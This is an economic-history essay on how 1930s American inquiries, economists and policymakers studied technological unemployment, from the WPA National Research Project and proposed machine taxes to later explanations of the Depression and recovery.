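Neisser complained that most American textbooks avoided technological unemployment because the facts seemed to contradict orthodox theory. More than eighty years later, Küsters and Schneider found that economics textbooks still left it out, although articles in leading journals broadly agreed that technical change may cause unemployment. Neisser found gaps in other economists' proofs and concluded from them that machines could cause permanent unemployment. He also thought the public exaggerated its extent,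 based on preliminary empirical work that he did not include in the article.

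## The federal inquiries of 1935 to 1941 and the proposal to tax machines

In late 1935 the federal government began a far larger investigation than any earlier one. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), a relief agency that hired unemployed people, set up the National Research Project to find out how new industrial methods affected employment. David Weintraub, who in 1932 had published his estimates of displacement and absorption in factories, directed the project, with Irving Kaplan as his deputy. Harry Hopkins, the head of the WPA, hoped to learn what caused unemployment, according to the WPA press release *Hopkins Expects Research Program to Yield Valuable Data on Unemployment Causes* (1936).

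Kaplan described the work to a meeting of statisticians in Washington in June 1937, and the Works Progress Administration published his paper as *The Research Program of the National Research Project*. The staff had surveyed more than 700 manufacturing plants, along with farms, mines and railroads, and had collected the job histories of more than 20,000 workers, about eight times as many as the three studies of 1928 to 1931 had covered. Thirteen railroads supplied personnel records for another 400,000 workers.

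Kaplan measured the labor in a whole production process because a new machine usually changes the work around it, so comparing one machine with another led to errors. Even whole factories were hard to compare, since one car maker bought its carburetors while another made its own. The staff also asked machine builders how many hours of labor went into particular machines. If a machine takes 5,000 hours to build and saves 2,000 hours a year, it has to run two and a half years before it saves any labor overall.

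Some of the job histories came from towns where a machine had changed work abruptly. In Manchester, New Hampshire, a cigar factory had mechanized and replaced its large male workforce with far fewer women. In Millville, New Jersey, a textile mill had hired some of the workers who lost their jobs at a mechanized glassworks. The staff had trouble finding enough former workers from Manchester's huge Amoskeag textile mills, which had shut down, because so many had moved away. Clague and Couper had also struggled to find enough workers in Hartford.

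One study included a comparison group, which the earlier surveys had lacked. The staff interviewed employees whom the Worthington Pump company had transferred from Holyoke, Massachusetts, to Harrison, New Jersey, and people in the same occupations who already worked in Harrison. This could show how the transferred workers' careers differed from those of similar employees. But all the transferred workers had kept a job with the company, so the comparison could not measure the effects of losing one.

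### A coal-loading machine and nine men

Kaplan doubted that anyone could separate "technological unemployment" from the rest. His main example was a coal mine that installs a loading machine, keeps some of the men who had loaded coal by hand and dismisses the others. It seems obvious that the machine displaced the dismissed men, but Kaplan changed the circumstances several times:

- The mine would have had to close without the machine, because another mine or another fuel was taking its customers.
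- The machine keeps this mine in business, and a competing mine dismisses workers instead.
- The mine had already closed, and the owner installs the machine in order to reopen with a different workforce.
- The mine produces more coal after installing the machine, then cuts production and jobs some time later.

The first case changes even the direction of the effect. Suppose a mine has 100 hand loaders and needs only 60 men after it installs the machine. The machine eliminated 40 jobs there if the mine could have continued without it, but saved 60 if the mine would otherwise have closed. An observer sees 40 dismissals either way, because the two situations differ only in the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the machine.

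Kaplan then imagined nine men whom everyone agreed a machine had displaced. Their plant kept two of them, but one of the two took the job of someone else, whom the plant dismissed. One man found work at a new business and another at an old one. One opened a grocery store, one peddled shoelaces, one fell ill, one went on vacation and one was looking for a job.

Only the man looking for a job clearly counts as unemployed because of the machine. The total rises to two if it includes the person who lost his job to one of the nine, and to three if the man selling shoelaces would have preferred a regular job. It could reach five with the sick man and the one on vacation. A count of displaced workers would still be nine, and it would leave out the person who lost his job indirectly.

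Kaplan concluded that few people looking for work "can be labelled for the source of their unemployment". Asking employers doesn't solve this problem, whether they attribute layoffs to a loading machine or, as some companies now do, to AI. Employers can report why they dismissed someone, but they usually don't know what their competitors did or why the person is still out of work a year later.

His argument is weaker against estimates for groups. A researcher might compare 50 mines that installed loaders with 50 similar mines that did not, and estimate the average change in jobs without deciding why any particular miner was unemployed. But if the mechanized mines took customers from the others, the comparison mines would lose jobs too, and the difference between the groups would understate the machine's effect on a mine that installed it. To avoid this, the researcher would need comparison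 mines that sold coal in a different market.

### Who got the jobs at the radio factories

The most detailed local work was in Philadelphia, where the project collaborated with the University of Pennsylvania. The Works Progress Administration's *Philadelphia Labor Market Studies* (1938) traced weavers and loom fixers, the mechanics who kept the looms running, after mill closures put them out of work. In another part of the series, the economists Gladys Palmer and Ada Stoflet studied workers hired by a growing industry.

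Radio manufacturing was the kind of new industry that optimists expected to absorb displaced workers. Palmer and Stoflet found that a fifth of the industry's Philadelphia workforce in 1936 had never had a job before. An eighth were former employees, and the remaining two-thirds or so were fairly young people from many different industries. The factories needed some skilled machinists and cabinetmakers, but hired only the younger ones.

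For every 1,000 jobs in radio, about 200 went to people who had just started work. An older weaver could have little chance of a job in a radio factory even when the industry was hiring thousands of people. He might have benefited indirectly if a younger man left a job to join a radio factory and his old employer hired a replacement. But if most of the young recruits had been unemployed, they left few vacancies.

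Many long spells of unemployment continued after business recovered. In 1937 a fifth of Philadelphia's unemployed men had been without their old jobs for at least five years, according to another of the Works Progress Administration's Philadelphia studies. They had lost those jobs in 1932 or earlier, when output was collapsing. A factory that recovered with fewer workers per unit of output would have had less reason to rehire them, so the slump and new production methods could both have kept the same man out of work.

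A survey taken on a single day is more likely to count people with long spells of unemployment than people with short ones, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of men who lost a job stayed unemployed for five years. If twelve men are each out of work for a different month of the year and a thirteenth is out of work all year, a survey on any date will find two unemployed men. Half of the unemployed it finds will be long-term unemployed, although only one of the thirteen men had a long spell.

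### How much more the country had to produce

Kaplan proposed comparing, for the whole economy, the labor that new methods saved with the labor that extra production required, while allowing for a growing labor force. Weintraub and Posner (1937) wrote *Unemployment and increasing productivity* for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. They considered how far output had to exceed its 1929 level before unemployment could return to its 1929 level.

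The calculation multiplies two ratios:

output needed ÷ 1929 output = (workers needed ÷ 1929 workers) × (output per worker ÷ 1929 output per worker)

The civilian labor force grew by about 10 percent between 1929 and 1937, from 49.2 million to 54.0 million, according to Lebergott's later figures. Employment also had to grow by about 10 percent to bring the unemployment rate back to its 1929 level of 3.2 percent. How much output had to grow to employ that many people depended on output per worker.

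| Rise in output per worker since 1929 | Output needed in 1937, compared with 1929 |
|---|---|
| None | +10% |
| 5% | +15% |
| 10% | +21% |
| 20% | +32% |

Even without new machines, a return to 1929 output would have left several million more people unemployed than in 1929, which helps explain why unemployment was still so high in 1937.

The calculation assumes that the size of the labor force does not depend on the number of jobs. But a wife or son might look for work because the father had lost his job, and stop looking when the father found another. The calculation also assumes that the mix of products does not matter, although an extra million dollars spent on restaurant meals supports more jobs than a million spent on electricity. Working hours also matter, because a shorter week lowers output per worker and so reduces the output needed. Bakvis's objection to the 1966 rule applies here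 too, since growth in output may raise output per worker.

Output per worker did keep rising. Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* puts labor productivity growth outside farming and government at almost 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, or about 40 percent in total. *Economic Growth and Recovery in the US* attributes output growth in this period almost entirely to total factor productivity. Together these findings suggest that output was roughly 40 percent higher in 1941 than in 1929, well above every target in the table.

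Lebergott counted 5.6 million unemployed people in 1941, or 9.9 percent of the labor force. On his figures, employment was only about 6 percent higher than in 1929, while the labor force was 14 percent larger. If output was 40 percent higher than in 1929, output per worker must have risen by about 32 percent. At that productivity, output would have had to be about 50 percent above its 1929 level to bring unemployment back to the 1929 rate.

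This result depends heavily on Lebergott's decision to count people in government relief jobs as unemployed. *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* counts them as employed, which lowers the unemployment rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points. That would put the 1941 rate at roughly 3 to 6 percent, perhaps close to the 1929 level. Weintraub and Posner still asked a good question, because answering it showed that a full recovery in production would not mean a full recovery in employment. But such a calculation can't predict whether businesses and governments will spend enough to reach the required output, and by 1941 military orders were adding to demand.

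### Compton, the round table and Congress

Public concern about machines outlasted Technocracy. Fledderus and Van Kleek, in a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, recalled that employment recovered more slowly than production after 1933 and that people increasingly spoke of technological unemployment. A new recession in 1938 made the public more anxious.

That December Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an essay on the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment". *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (2024) describes it as a response to widespread fear that new machinery in factories and on farms was destroying jobs. For industry as a whole, Compton wrote, "technological unemployment is a myth", because inventions had created new industries and lower prices had allowed more people to buy goods. But he thought it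 could be a very serious problem for a town whose mill had closed or for a craft that a new method had replaced.

Compton's two claims are compatible, since a country can gain jobs while a mill town loses them. The evidence for the second was much better, because the surveys of displaced workers had already shown that changing jobs could take months and end in lower pay. For the first, Compton repeated Douglas's account of how compensation works but did not show that it was working in 1938, when unemployment was still very high.

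In October 1939 *Fortune* published the conclusions of a round table of company heads, bankers, economists, farm and union leaders, and a senator, under the title *How can the U.S. achieve full employment?* (Petruccelli, 1939). They estimated that about ten million people were unemployed but admitted that nobody knew the exact number. They distinguished three kinds of unemployment:

| Kind | Cause |
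|---|---|
| Cyclical | A general fall in business |
| Structural | Technological or other changes in particular industries |
| Frictional | Seasons, individual plant closures and workers' own choices |

The members thought that fewer than three million people would be unemployed for frictional reasons, which left at least seven million unemployed because of the business cycle or technology. They did not try to estimate how many belonged to each group. They agreed that technical progress required businesses to pass on some of their savings through lower prices and higher wages, although they doubted that lower prices would lead people to buy many more matches.

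Most members believed private investment could eventually provide full employment if government, business and unions removed the obstacles to it. Several thought private opportunities would be much smaller than in the past, so public investment would have to fill a permanent gap. Their view was close to Hansen's by then, and they attributed unemployment to too little investment rather than too many machines.

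A month or so later, Time reported figures that seemed to support the pessimists. The index of factory and mine production reached 120 in October 1939, above its 1937 peak of 118, but more than a million fewer people had jobs. The magazine attributed much of the difference to better machinery, such as faster grinders in car plants. Production had risen by about 2 percent. If employment outside farming was around 35 million, it had fallen by about 3 percent, so output per worker had grown by about 5 percent in two years.

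That was an ordinary rate of growth, and even this estimate mixes two different groups of workers. The production index left out shops, construction and most services, while the employment figure apparently included them. A million construction jobs could therefore have disappeared without any change in factory methods. *Time* itself warned that the index gave some industries too much weight.

The last major inquiry was by the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress had created in June 1938 to study the concentration of economic power. Its members came from the Senate, the House and six federal agencies. The committee held hearings on technology from April 8 to 26, 1940, and the record fills almost 1,400 printed pages. *Unemployment and technological change* (Gill, 1940), a short WPA report, drew on testimony that Gill and Weintraub had given, apparently at these hearings. Studying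 technology as part of an inquiry into monopoly raised the problem that Hansen had described in 1931, since a firm without competitors could reduce its costs and keep its prices high.

### Thirty hours and limits on machinery

Some politicians and union leaders had acted before these inquiries began. In 1933 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama proposed to ban from interstate trade any goods made by people who worked more than six hours a day or five days a week. He wanted employers to share out the available work, and the American Federation of Labor supported the bill. The Senate passed it that April by 53 votes to 30.

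A factory with 1,000 people working 40 hours a week uses 40,000 hours of labor. If it cut the week to 30 hours, it would need 1,333 people for the same output. At 50 cents an hour, each person's weekly pay would fall from $20 to $15. Keeping weekly pay at $20 would raise the hourly cost of labor by a third, which might lead the employer to raise prices, make less or buy more machines. The gain of 333 jobs therefore assumes that output and methods stay the same.

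Critics of a shorter week also estimated that making up the shortage of houses, machines and other durable goods would take eight or nine million additional workers at existing hours. They argued that cutting hours again would create a labor shortage and keep living standards low. A labor shortage could have been a serious problem in a full recovery, but that was a poor reason to make people wait for jobs while sales were still weak.

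President Franklin Roosevelt's administration considered Black's bill too rigid and promoted the National Industrial Recovery Act instead. Black's bill never became law. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a standard week of 44 hours, falling to 40 by 1940, and allowed longer hours if the employer paid overtime.

Factory hours had already fallen a good deal by then, which gives a rough idea of how many jobs work-sharing could preserve. In 1937 factories employed roughly nine million wage earners for about 40 hours a week. At the older 50-hour week, the same total hours would have required 7.2 million people, 1.8 million fewer. This is an upper estimate of the jobs that shorter hours preserved, because a longer week at a lower cost might have let factories sell more and so employ more people.

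The Recovery Act, passed in June 1933, let each industry write a code to regulate wages, hours and competition. Some of these codes also limited machinery. The cotton textile code allowed mills to run their productive machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. Mill owners wanted this limit because they blamed low prices on too much cloth. The limit spread production across more mills, but it could also discourage owners from buying machines that would sit idle at night.

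The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935. The codes had lasted less than two years and had changed wages, hours and prices while limiting machinery, so comparing employment before and after a code cannot show how many jobs the machinery limits saved.

### Taxes on machines

Taxing machines had more support among the public than among economists. In *The Machine Taxers*, Woirol (2018) traces a loose national movement that began with conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers and eventually produced federal proposals. An early version reached Congress in 1935, when a Senate committee was considering the Economic Security Act, which became the Social Security Act.

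The plan came from Philip Ickler of Portland, Oregon, who testified at a hearing and represented only himself. Ickler thought that since drivers paid for roads through taxes on cars and gasoline, the owners of machines should help pay for the unemployment their machines caused. He proposed a tax of $1 for every $100 that a machine cost when new, with lower payments in later years. The money would support unemployment insurance and old-age pensions, and workers would contribute 50 cents a week to each.

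Ickler expected the machine tax to raise $2.5 billion a year. To raise that much from the first-year payments of $1 per $100, businesses would have had to buy $250 billion worth of new machines every year. That was about four times the national income in 1936, which was about $60 billion based on the *Fortune* round table's figure of $470 a person. The lower payments in later years would have added revenue, but even if every machine stayed in use for twenty years, its owner would have paid only $6.25 per $100 in all. Businesses would still have had to buy $40 billion worth of machines a year.

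The tax would also have done little to slow displacement, and Ickler did not want to drive machines out of use. A $10,000 machine that replaced five workers earning $1,000 a year each would save $5,000 in wages annually. The owner would pay $100 in tax the first year and less afterward, so the tax would hardly affect the decision to buy. A tax large enough to stop the purchase would protect the five jobs for a time, but would collect nothing from that machine for pensions or insurance. Congress financed the new programs mainly with payroll taxes, which slightly raised the cost of labor relative to machines.

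Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, who chaired the Temporary National Economic Committee, introduced a more ambitious bill in early 1940. It would have taxed machinery that displaced workers and cut taxes for employers who used as much hand labor as possible. *All Labor-Displacing Machinery Would Be Taxed Under New Bill*, a hostile newspaper column by Bruckart, reported that O'Mahoney wanted to stimulate private industry because government could not provide enough jobs. Senator George Norris of Nebraska feared that the tax would stop progress and remove the reason to invent anything.

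The bill also faced the problem Kaplan had described with his coal mine. An official would have to decide which machines displaced labor, and a loading machine that kept a mine open might owe the same tax as one that replaced half the workforce. Bruckart doubted that any group in Washington could classify machines, and joked that the tax might one day apply to his typewriter. Rewarding hand labor avoided some of these decisions, but a clothing workshop would then pay less than an oil refinery even if the refinery had never dismissed anyone.

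Congress did not pass O'Mahoney's bill, so there are no data on how a federal machine tax affects employment. Woirol found that the movement for a machine tax faded rapidly after 1940. Its supporters had given few details of how a tax would work, and opponents kept accusing them of being against progress. Keynes's followers also offered a way to reduce unemployment without having to decide which jobs machines had taken.

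## What economic historians concluded about machines and the Depression

Few economic historians now think that machines caused the Depression. In his January 1940 State of the Union address, President Roosevelt said that efficient industry had left the country with a "surplus of our labor" for which it still had no jobs. *The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009), a study of technology and employment between 1909 and 1949, shows that he had made similar claims since at least 1935.

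According to *Still Fettered After All These Years* (Eichengreen, 2002), the closest thing to a consensus is that central banks made serious mistakes and the international financial system spread the damage. Banking crises and the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold, then pushed prices down further in some countries than in others. *Wage Theory, New Deal Labor Policy, and the Great Depression* (Kaufman, 2012) notes that economists still disagree about how much weight to give money, bank failures and gold, but tend to combine all three in one account.

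Falling prices especially hurt people with debts. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel would need to sell 1,000 bushels to repay the loan. If the price fell to 50 cents, the farmer would need to sell 2,000 bushels and would have much less to spend on anything else. According to Field's *Economic Growth and Recovery in the United States, 1919-1941* (2013), prices fell steeply after 1929, thousands of banks failed, and private investment dropped by 87 percent in three years. Field argues that only a collapse in spending can explain what happened, because the country had the same factories, workers and technical knowledge in 1933 as in 1929 and could still produce as much as before.

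A minority of economists, including Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian, put more of the blame on wages. They argue that President Hoover pressed employers not to cut pay and that Roosevelt's policies later raised it, which made workers too expensive to hire. Field replies that factory workers' hourly wages fell by 21 percent between 1929 and 1933, though prices fell further. Slichter and his critics had a similar dispute about wages, but here neither side needs machines to explain the slump.

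### Productivity during the collapse

If new machines had directly caused the rise in unemployment, employers would have produced about as much with fewer workers, and output per worker would have risen sharply. The table combines Lebergott's employment figures with Field's output figures to check this.

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (1929 = 100) | 100 | 73 | 105 | 140 |
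| People employed (millions) | 47.6 | 38.8 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| Output per worker (1929 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 108 | 132 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.2% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% |

Between 1929 and 1933, output fell by 27 percent and employment by nearly a fifth, so output per worker fell by about 10 percent. Alexopoulos and Cohen found that productivity was recovering by 1934, when unemployment was falling too. If machines had caused the unemployment, productivity should have risen as unemployment rose.

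Firms had more workers and equipment than their shrunken orders required, but neither had become less capable. A study by Robert Inklaar and colleagues, cited in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), identifies this excess as the main reason measured productivity fell in manufacturing.

Output per hour held up better than output per worker, because many people worked shorter weeks. Fabricant found that factories used far fewer man-hours per unit in 1931 than in 1929, so some employers were still finding ways to save labor as the slump deepened. Those savings added to the job losses, but they were small compared with the fall in output.

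Low unemployment before the slump is evidence against the idea that machines caused it indirectly, by displacing workers who then cut their spending. Those cuts could have reduced sales, left factories idle and so lowered output per worker, but many workers would have to have been displaced before the slump began. Only 3.2 percent of the labor force was unemployed in 1929, after a decade in which total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by more than 5 percent a year.

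A better version of the indirect argument is about who received the gains. Field found that factory workers' real hourly wages rose far less than their productivity in the 1920s, so almost all the gains went to owners. Hansen had warned that displaced workers might not find new jobs if owners left such gains unspent. However, consumption kept growing until 1929, because most people had jobs and could buy more on credit. The unequal division of the gains may have left households more vulnerable, but it does not explain why spending collapsed when it did or why it fell so far.

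### Countries that left the gold standard

Governments on the gold standard promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold. If gold was leaving the country, the central bank had to raise interest rates or restrict credit to keep that promise, even during a slump. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, the United States in 1933 and France in 1936. Economists can therefore check whether each country recovered when it changed its monetary policy.

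Eichengreen and Sachs (1985), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, found that countries benefited from letting their currencies lose value against gold. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, used annual data for 24 countries and found that depressions were much worse in countries that stayed on gold and in those with panic-prone banks.

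These comparisons do not prove that leaving gold caused the recovery, since governments chose when to leave and may have differed in other ways. *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2024) tries to address this problem with more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations from 27 countries. The American Economic Association's summary of that work, *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), charts twelve countries that left gold on clearly defined dates. Prices were falling in all twelve before the departure and stabilized soon afterward in most of them. Output rebounded in many countries, especially the United States, but kept falling in several others.

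After further tests, Ellison and colleagues concluded that leaving the gold standard led people to expect higher prices, which lowered the real cost of borrowing. If a shopkeeper borrows $100 at 5 percent to buy goods and prices fall by 10 percent over the year, the goods sell for $90 and the debt is $105. If prices stay the same, the goods sell for $100, so borrowing costs the shopkeeper $10 less at the same interest rate.

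None of these economists compared how mechanized the countries were, so their results do not rule out some role for machines. The United States had both highly mechanized factories and an unusually deep slump. But prices stopped falling soon after a change in monetary policy. That timing would be hard to explain if machines were the main cause, because the successful machines Jerome studied took years to spread, whereas a government can leave the gold standard in a day.

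### Romer on the American recovery

The American economy grew more than 8 percent a year between 1933 and 1937, and more than 10 percent a year between 1938 and 1941. Romer (1991), in *What Ended the Great Depression?*, attributed nearly all of this recovery to a growing money supply. The United States raised the dollar price of gold when it left the gold standard, and from 1935 investors worried about war moved their wealth out of Europe. Both changes brought gold into the country and allowed the money supply to grow nearly 10 percent a year from 1933 to 1937. Real interest rates fell, and people and businesses bought more of the things they usually paid for with borrowed money.

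To estimate how much this mattered, Romer used two recessions, in 1921 and 1938. In the year before each one, the government had tightened its budget and the Federal Reserve had restricted money for reasons that she judged unrelated to the state of business. She assumed that:

change in output = (effect of money × monetary change) + (effect of the budget × budget change)

She had one equation from each recession, so she could solve for the two unknown effects. It helped that the recessions differed, with the budget balance tightening by 8.8 percent of national output in 1920 but by only 2.2 percent in 1937.

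Romer then calculated that if the money supply had grown at its usual rate after 1933, output would have been about 25 percent lower in 1937 than it was, and nearly 50 percent lower in 1942. Government spending and taxes made little difference before the war because they had not changed enough.

Two equations with two unknowns always give an exact answer, so the method offers no check on that answer. If something else helped cause either recession, Romer's estimate of the effect of money is too high. Field doubts that the Federal Reserve's actions mattered so much in 1937, because banks held far more reserves than even the new rules required. He gives more weight to the end of a large payment to war veterans and to the new payroll taxes for Social Security. Economists have also pointed to rising car prices after workers at General Motors and Chrysler unionized.

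Romer's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but she and Field both attribute the recovery mainly to higher spending. Employers hired millions of people between 1933 and 1941 while their production methods were improving rapidly.

### Unemployment during and after the war

In 1937 Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, wrote that many of the unemployed "may never get jobs again" because machines and younger people had taken their places. But in 1944 only 670,000 people were unemployed by Lebergott's count, or 1.2 percent of the civilian labor force, although factories had better machines than in 1937.

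Unemployment fell partly because the armed forces took millions of people out of the job market, growing from about 600,000 in 1939 to more than 12 million at their peak. Civilian employment also grew, reaching about 54 million in 1944, over 6 million more than in 1929. Many of these workers were women or older people who had not been looking for work before the war.

Postwar figures are better evidence than wartime ones, because most soldiers had returned and military orders had shrunk. In 1948 unemployment was 3.8 percent, close to its 1929 level, despite two more decades of technical progress. Machines had not made a large part of the labor force permanently unnecessary.

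This does not prove that displaced workers would have found jobs without the war. Government orders had ended the shortage of spending by 1942, and households came out of the war with savings and a backlog of things to buy. Douglas had expected the cost savings from machines to lead to re-employment. The war showed that employers would hire the unemployed if there was enough demand for their products, which is closer to Keynes's argument.

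### Two counts of the unemployed

Lebergott counted people in government relief jobs as unemployed because they had no regular job. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby published figures that count them as employed because they were working for pay.

| Year | Lebergott | Darby |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| 1935 | 20.1% | 14.2% |
| 1937 | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| 1938 | 19.0% | 12.5% |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 9.5% |
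| 1941 | 9.9% | 6.0% |

Darby's figures are better for measuring how many people had work and an income. Lebergott's are more useful for judging whether ordinary employers were absorbing the unemployed, since the government created relief jobs for people those employers had not hired. Both series show unemployment rising during the slump, falling during the recovery and remaining well above its 1929 level in 1940.

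The choice also changes estimates of productivity. The national accounts count relief workers' wages as output, but Lebergott's employment figures exclude the workers. Adding about 2.8 million of them to employment in 1937 reduces the rise in output per worker since 1929 from 8 percent to about 2 percent.

Neither series shows how long people stayed unemployed. Bakker and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of the unemployed in 1940 were long-term unemployed, even without counting relief workers. The economic historian Robert Margo, who reviewed the subject in *Employment and Unemployment in the 1930s*, used individual census returns from 1940 to study who these people were. Relief workers had often gone years without a regular job, and Margo thought some preferred steady relief work to a private job that might soon end.

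If so, counting every relief worker as unemployed exaggerates how many people were looking for a regular job, while counting them all as employed hides how many had failed to find one. Long spells out of work could also make people harder to employ, however they had lost their jobs. If a machinist had lost his job in 1932 to the slump rather than to a machine and had not worked since, an employer might still turn him down because his skills were out of date.

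### Rapid technical progress in the 1930s

Roosevelt was right that industry had become much more efficient. Field compared the private economy outside farming in 1929 and 1941. Total hours worked and the stock of buildings and equipment were about the same in both years, but output was 33 to 38 percent higher in 1941, depending on how economists adjust for prices.

Field calculated total factor productivity by giving labor three times as much weight as capital:

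total factor productivity growth = output growth − (¾ × labor growth) − (¼ × capital growth)

Labor and capital had barely grown, so almost all of the increase in output counted as productivity growth, at 2.3 to 2.5 percent a year. When Field estimated how productive the economy would have been in 1941 with unemployment as low as in 1948, the growth rate rose to nearly 3 percent. He concluded that no comparable period in American history had seen faster progress.

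Some of this progress came from research. Company research laboratories employed 6,274 people in 1927 and 27,777 in 1940, and the number grew even in the worst years of the slump. New paved roads made trucks more useful and helped railroads get goods to customers. Railroads also learned to share freight cars more efficiently. They carried slightly more freight in 1941 than in 1929, with a quarter to a third fewer workers, locomotives and freight cars.

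Bakker and colleagues think Field's estimate is too high. They counted 1941 workers as a larger input than the same number of 1929 workers, because workers had more schooling by 1941. They also gave more weight to equipment that provides more service each year relative to its price. Their figures include farming, so they are best compared with older figures that also include it.

| Period | Total factor productivity growth per year |
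|---|---|
| 1929–1941, older estimate | 2.27% |
| 1929–1941, revised estimate | 1.86% |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98% |
| 1960–1973 | 2.21% |

On the revised figures, progress in the 1930s was fast but slower than after the war. Bakker and colleagues also reject Field's adjustment for unemployment in 1941. By Darby's method, unemployment had already fallen to 6 percent that year, and wages and prices were rising quickly, which suggests the economy had little spare capacity. In the published version of their paper, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), they call it "unlikely" that the 1930s had the century's fastest growth in total factor productivity.

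The revision matters less for employment than for the history of invention. It mostly shifts credit for part of the growth in output per hour to better-educated workers and better equipment. Whatever the reason for that growth, employers needed fewer hours of work to produce the same goods by 1941.

### How rising productivity slowed hiring

Field blames the slump on a fall in spending, but he also thinks rapid productivity growth slowed the recovery in employment. He writes that workers' fears about new technology "had a basis over the short to medium term". In 1937, for example, output was about 5 percent above its 1929 level, but employers needed fewer people to produce it.

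Producing the output of 1937 at 1929 output per worker would have taken about 50 million people. Lebergott counted only 46.3 million with jobs, a difference of 3.7 million, or nearly half of the 7.7 million unemployed. The difference falls to less than a million if relief workers count as employed.

Neither figure measures how many people machines had put out of work. The calculation assumes that output would have been the same without the improvements in productivity. It also covers 1929 to 1937, and without the slump in between, output would probably have grown enough to keep most of the people counted at work.

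Field estimated that the economy could have produced $110.9 billion of goods and services in 1937, compared with the $91.9 billion it did produce. About half of the gap came from weak construction. In the 1920s, developers had divided land into far more building lots than they could sell, many of them in places badly laid out for cars. By the 1930s, builders often had to trace several owners and settle old taxes and mortgages before building on them. If construction had returned to its usual share of investment, output would have been about 11 percent higher, and employers would have needed several million more workers with the same machines. Rising productivity had raised the output needed for full employment, as Weintraub and Posner had calculated, but spending was too low to support that much output.

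Better methods may also have held back business investment. When Cadillac moved drive-train production from four floors onto one in 1933, it freed three floors for other uses and had less reason to build. Across the private economy outside farming, output per unit of capital rose by about 36 percent between 1929 and 1941. Firms could therefore expand production without buying many new buildings and machines, which meant less work for builders and machine makers.

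### Szostak and Bernstein

Two economic historians gave technology a larger role than Field did. In *Technological Innovation and the Great Depression* (1995), Rick Szostak distinguished new products from new ways of making existing ones. A new product, such as the radio, gives households something to buy and firms a reason to build factories. A new process, such as a faster assembly line, lets firms make the same goods with less labor and often less capital. Szostak argued that firms adopted many new processes in the 1920s but introduced few important new products from the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s, so consumption and investment weakened together.

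Lederer had made a similar distinction in 1931. Some of Field's evidence also supports Szostak. Manufacturers became much more efficient in the 1920s and needed less new equipment and floor space in the 1930s. Several famous products arrived too late to help, including commercial television, which began broadcasting in 1939, and nylon stockings, which went on sale nationally in May 1940.

But households still wanted to buy existing products when they had the money. About 3 percent of American households had a mechanical refrigerator at the end of the 1920s, and 44 percent had one by 1940. Carmakers also produced slightly more cars in the twelve years from 1930 to 1941 than in the eleven years from 1919 to 1929, although annual production stayed below its 1929 peak.

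Timing is a bigger problem for Szostak's argument. A shortage of new products would probably weaken spending gradually, but investment fell 87 percent in three years. The shortage also cannot easily explain why economies tended to recover after leaving the gold standard. It may have made the economy more vulnerable in 1929 and weakened the recovery, but there is little evidence that it could have caused such a collapse without the monetary and banking crises.

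In *The Great Depression: Delayed Recovery and Economic Change in America* (1987), Michael Bernstein mainly sought to explain why the Depression lasted so long. He argued that the financial crash struck in the middle of a long shift from older industries, such as steel, textiles and lumber, to newer ones, such as chemicals, processed food and household appliances. Some of the newer industries did well even in the 1930s, but they were too small to make up for the others.

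Suppose older industries employ 5 million people and cut their workforce by 10 percent, while newer industries employ 500,000. The newer industries would have to double in size to replace the lost jobs. They might do this in several years in a prosperous decade, but in a slump banks are reluctant to lend and families put off buying refrigerators. The shift between industries then stalls, and the newer ones have too few jobs for the workers the older ones no longer need.

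Bernstein's account fits the evidence from Philadelphia, where growing radio factories hired mostly young people and older textile workers stayed unemployed for years. It also does not assume that machines caused the slump. The main objection is that the recovery was not slow. The economy grew by more than 8 percent a year after 1933, and Romer attributes the high unemployment that remained to how far output had fallen. Bernstein could reply that money and spending had to grow at an extraordinary rate because industry was so poorly placed to recover without that growth.

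The war did not settle this disagreement. Military orders gave work to steel mills and textile factories as well as to newer industries, so workers could return to their old industries. A peacetime recovery would have depended more on whether they could move to new ones.

### Counting books about new technology

Most of this evidence concerns one slump, and it is hard to separate the effects of technology from everything else that happened in the 1930s. Alexopoulos and Cohen instead looked for a pattern from 1909 to 1949. To measure when new technologies came onto the market, they used the Library of Congress catalog to count the new technology books American publishers brought out each year. They reasoned that publishers bring out manuals and textbooks when people start using a new technology, whereas a patent may come years earlier and lead to nothing.

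Alexopoulos and Cohen then predicted each year's employment and number of new titles from the previous year's figures for both, allowing for long-term trends. When publishers brought out many more technology books than predicted, they treated this as a technology shock, meaning a sudden burst of new technology, and tracked employment over the next several years. They assumed that the effect would take at least a year to begin.

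| Type of technology | Effect on employment |
|---|---|
| All technology | Positive, but mostly too uncertain to rule out no effect |
| Electrical | Positive |
| Automotive | Positive |
| Manufacturing and mechanical | No clear effect on total employment |

Economic historians found no sign that bursts of new technology reduced employment. After six years, changes in automotive technology accounted for nearly 30 percent of the variation in factory employment and nearly 20 percent of the variation in the unemployment rate. Electrical technology accounted for about 12.5 percent of the variation in unemployment.

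The difference between technologies partly fits Szostak's argument. Cars and electrical goods were products that people wanted to buy, and they created work in garages, power stations and shops. Manufacturing technology mainly changed how factories made things. Alexopoulos and Cohen suggest that it eliminated some jobs and created others, such as building and repairing machines, so that the two effects canceled out.

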